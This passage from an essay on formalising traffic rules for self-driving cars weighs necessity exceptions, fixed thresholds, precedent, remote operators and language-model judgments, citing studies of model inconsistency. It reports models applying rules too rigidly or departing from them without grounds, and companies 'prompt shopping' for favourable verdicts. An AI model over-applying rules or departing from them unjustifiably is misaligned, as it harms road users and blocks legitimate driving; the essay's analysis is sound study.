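Instead of listing exceptions, the designers could write a single one that permits breaking a rule when this is necessary. French traffic law has a clause of this kind. As Morignot and Nashashibi quote it, vehicles must stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". That clause concerns leaving the roadway, not crossing a line, but one can test its wording on the car behind the lorry, alongside a looser version:

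| Why the car has stopped | Absolute emergency? | Necessary to continue the journey? |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry ahead is on fire and the car can't reverse | yes | yes |
| The lorry has broken down and will be there for hours | no | yes |
| The lorry is unloading and needs ten more minutes | no | arguable |
| There is a queue at a red light | no | no, the queue will move |

The strict wording leaves the car stuck behind the broken-down lorry, which is the problem the exception was supposed to solve. The looser wording solves it, but "necessary" has open texture too. The prover would need necessity supplied as a fact, and deciding whether something was necessary is most of what a court does when a driver pleads necessity.

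A general exception can also do more damage than a specific one. If "necessary" can override every prohibition, one false label could permit the car to cross the line, run the red light and drive on the pavement. To prevent this, the designers would again have to list the rules that the exception can override.

A legal system can also accept some bad results. Hart thought legal rules always have an open "unless" clause whose contents nobody can specify in advance. Schauer disagrees. He thinks we sometimes accept a bad result because we don't want judges or police officers to change a rule whenever they think they know better. This seems at least as good a reason to deny that power to a car. Waiting behind the lorry and calling for help usually does little harm, whereas a mistaken crossing can kill someone.

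### Replacing the judgment with a number

A route planner can settle part of the question about necessity by checking whether the car has a lawful way round the lorry, such as turning back. But waiting is always lawful here, so the designers also need to say how long a wait is too long, which Morignot and Nashashibi leave to psychologists.

If the designers choose two minutes, the prover can apply the limit easily and everyone can know it in advance. But the car will then waste two minutes behind a lorry that has lost a wheel, and will cross the line behind a lorry whose driver is just closing the doors. Any fixed number will give some results like these. The definition of safe distance had the same weakness, because its formula was exact but somebody had to choose the braking rate.

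Leaving the number out also causes problems. In the 1990s Montana set no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague. If human drivers couldn't tell what the rule required, a labelling function probably couldn't either.

### Reasoning from decided cases

Courts decide what unclear words mean one case at a time. ADA Chronicles quotes a ruling that a person on roller skates, on stilts or in a wheelchair is still a pedestrian. Designers can use such rulings as constitutive norms. To extend the rulings to new cases, designers need a theory of what a precedent settles.

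*Closing the Loop* draws on Horty's account of precedent, in which a decision shows that some reasons outweigh others, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. For example, a driver might have three reasons to cross a solid line (the vehicle ahead has broken down, the oncoming lane is clearly visible, and an ambulance is waiting behind) and three reasons not to (rain, darkness and children nearby). Suppose a court excuses a driver who crossed in the rain because the vehicle ahead had broken down and the view was clear. The decision shows that these two reasons together outweigh rain.

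If the same thing happens in dry weather, the court has to excuse the driver again, because there is even less reason not to cross. The same is true if an ambulance is waiting. If it is dark as well as wet, the precedent doesn't settle the matter, because no court has weighed darkness. Each of the six reasons can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and this decision settles four.

More court decisions would settle more combinations of reasons, and *Closing the Loop* suggests that the remaining doubt shrinks as they accumulate. That is plausible for the six listed reasons, but open texture concerns reasons that nobody has listed, and each new one doubles the number of combinations. *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) also notes that a court may decline to follow a precedent that doesn't cover every legally relevant aspect of the new case. Few people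 go to court over crossing a solid line, so a car would probably run out of precedents quickly. When a precedent does settle the case, it gives the car a better reason for its action than a number its designers invented.

### Asking a person

A remote operator can look at the camera image and notice the lorry driver about to step into the road. Using an operator is probably the best way to handle the broken-down lorry, because waiting for an answer does little harm. However, it is slow, and the delays grow when many cars send requests at once.

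Two people may also disagree about what a rule means. COHUBICOL, a project on law and computation, imagines someone who rides a scooter up to the sign "No vehicles in the park". The rider decides that the rule concerns dangerous things such as cars, and goes in. A police officer issues a fine. If the rider had been a remote operator and the scooter a delivery robot, the operator's approval wouldn't have prevented the fine. A company can make its operators more consistent by having lawyers settle common questions beforehand, but the lawyers' answers are new rules, which also have doubtful cases.

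### Asking a language model

A classifier trained on past decisions can label a lorry as broken down in a fraction of a second, but it works best on cases like those in its training data, and open texture causes trouble in unfamiliar ones. A language model will answer almost any question, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that judges have begun to consult them. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C., used a language model in an animal-cruelty case to check whether it is common knowledge that a hot car can harm a dog. Supporters say that models are cheap and consistent, and that they reflect ordinary usage better than a judge with a dictionary does.

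Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether this is true. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims, each of which depended on the meaning of a phrase in the policy. They asked 15 models about each story, wording the question in nine ways, for example asking "yes or no" or "no or yes", or whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. A consistent model would have reached the same verdict on a story however the question was worded. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of story and model, the model gave both verdicts at least once. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 stories when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

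The headline figure makes GPT-4, the best model, look worse than it was. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories, and one of the wordings was a double negative that confuses people too. Its disagreement with human opinion is more worrying. In an earlier survey, about 30 people on average had judged each story. Even with a cut-off chosen to fit these answers, GPT-4's scores predicted the majority view only 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one story, paint leaks from a cracked bathtub under a policy that covers water from an "internal source". GPT-4's scores strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the customer was covered.

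Purushothama and colleagues tested old or small models, deliberately choosing ones with little training beyond the basic stages. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 items. The model applied a written safety policy rather than a law, but the task is similar. Running the same prompt again changed 6.3% of its verdicts, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed no more than that. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 59% of the verdicts changed, all in the right direction. The model therefore responded much more to the policy's meaning than to its wording, but 31% of its observed changes were on clear cases where the meaning had stayed the same.

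*JusticeAxis* (2026) looks at the choice between applying a rule too rigidly and departing from it without good grounds. It classifies each answer by the reference judgment it comes closest to:

| Model | Correct judgment | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

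The two strongest models in the table erred mostly by applying the rule too rigidly, which in a car would mean waiting behind the lorry. The weaker models more often departed from the rule without good reason, which is more dangerous on the road. A small model that fits in a car's own computer may therefore be a poor choice for this job.

A model's reliability can also change without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions had exceptions of their own. On one set with three levels, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% in March and 98.5% in April under the same model name. By April, a manufacturer that had tested the model in March would have been relying on outdated results.

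These results suggest a limited role for language models. The designers could use one fixed version of a model, ask it each question in several wordings, and add "necessary" to the facts only if all the answers agree. The log should record that the fact came from a model. Requiring agreement would reduce random errors but not errors common to all the answers, such as the mistake about the paint. A company that wanted its cars to cross more lines could also try different wordings until the model gave the answers it wanted, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

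### Can anyone apply the law mechanically?

Critics of mechanical application have a more basic objection. *Metis AI* (2026) relies on Wittgenstein's argument that a rule can't determine its own application, because one can make any action fit some reading of it. On this view, the practice of a community settles a new case. Concepts such as fairness are permanently in dispute, so any definition precise enough for a machine favors one side.

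Fuller went further and denied that any case is clear independent of the rule's purpose. He argued that we know a noisy car must stay out of the park because we already know roughly what the rule is for. A review on the legal website Jotwell suggests that Hart was thinking of purpose without noticing. A bicycle is obviously a vehicle, so Hart may have hesitated to apply the rule to bicycles only because some parks are for quiet walks and others allow cycling. If the critics are right, the formula "park, vehicle ⇒ O(¬enter)" omits the rule's purpose, which we rely on even in easy cases.

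Schauer replies convincingly that Fuller's truck is a problem for the rule only because it is a vehicle. If the citizens had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought the rule applied. So words must have some meaning apart from the purpose of a particular rule. Schauer adds that he can understand much of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency at first reading, although he knows nothing about the subject. A prover can therefore still be used in the many cases where nobody doubts what the words mean or wants a different result.

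Defenders of formalisation can accept that somebody has to interpret the law in the remaining cases, but they reply that a formula shows which interpretation somebody chose, so others can challenge and change it. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, the robot arm's compliance varied by up to 32.3 percentage points depending on how one rule was read. The paper concludes that even an apparently clear rule calls for legal judgment, and it proposes that each rule come with the exact measure its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice. If a company publishes a rule that its cars cross a solid line after two minutes with 150 metres of clear road, a cycling group can argue that 150 metres is too short. The group could not make that objection to a human driver's habits, and it would struggle to find the corresponding number in a neural network.

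This side of the argument seems stronger to me, but it depends on institutions that the formula doesn't create. A court interprets a rule after hearing from the people affected, while a designer interprets it in advance, for thousands of cars and for people who may never learn that there was a choice. The rider with the scooter can contest the fine, but a cyclist forced off the road by a car passing a lorry can contest the 150 metres only if the company has published that figure and somebody has the power to make the company change it.
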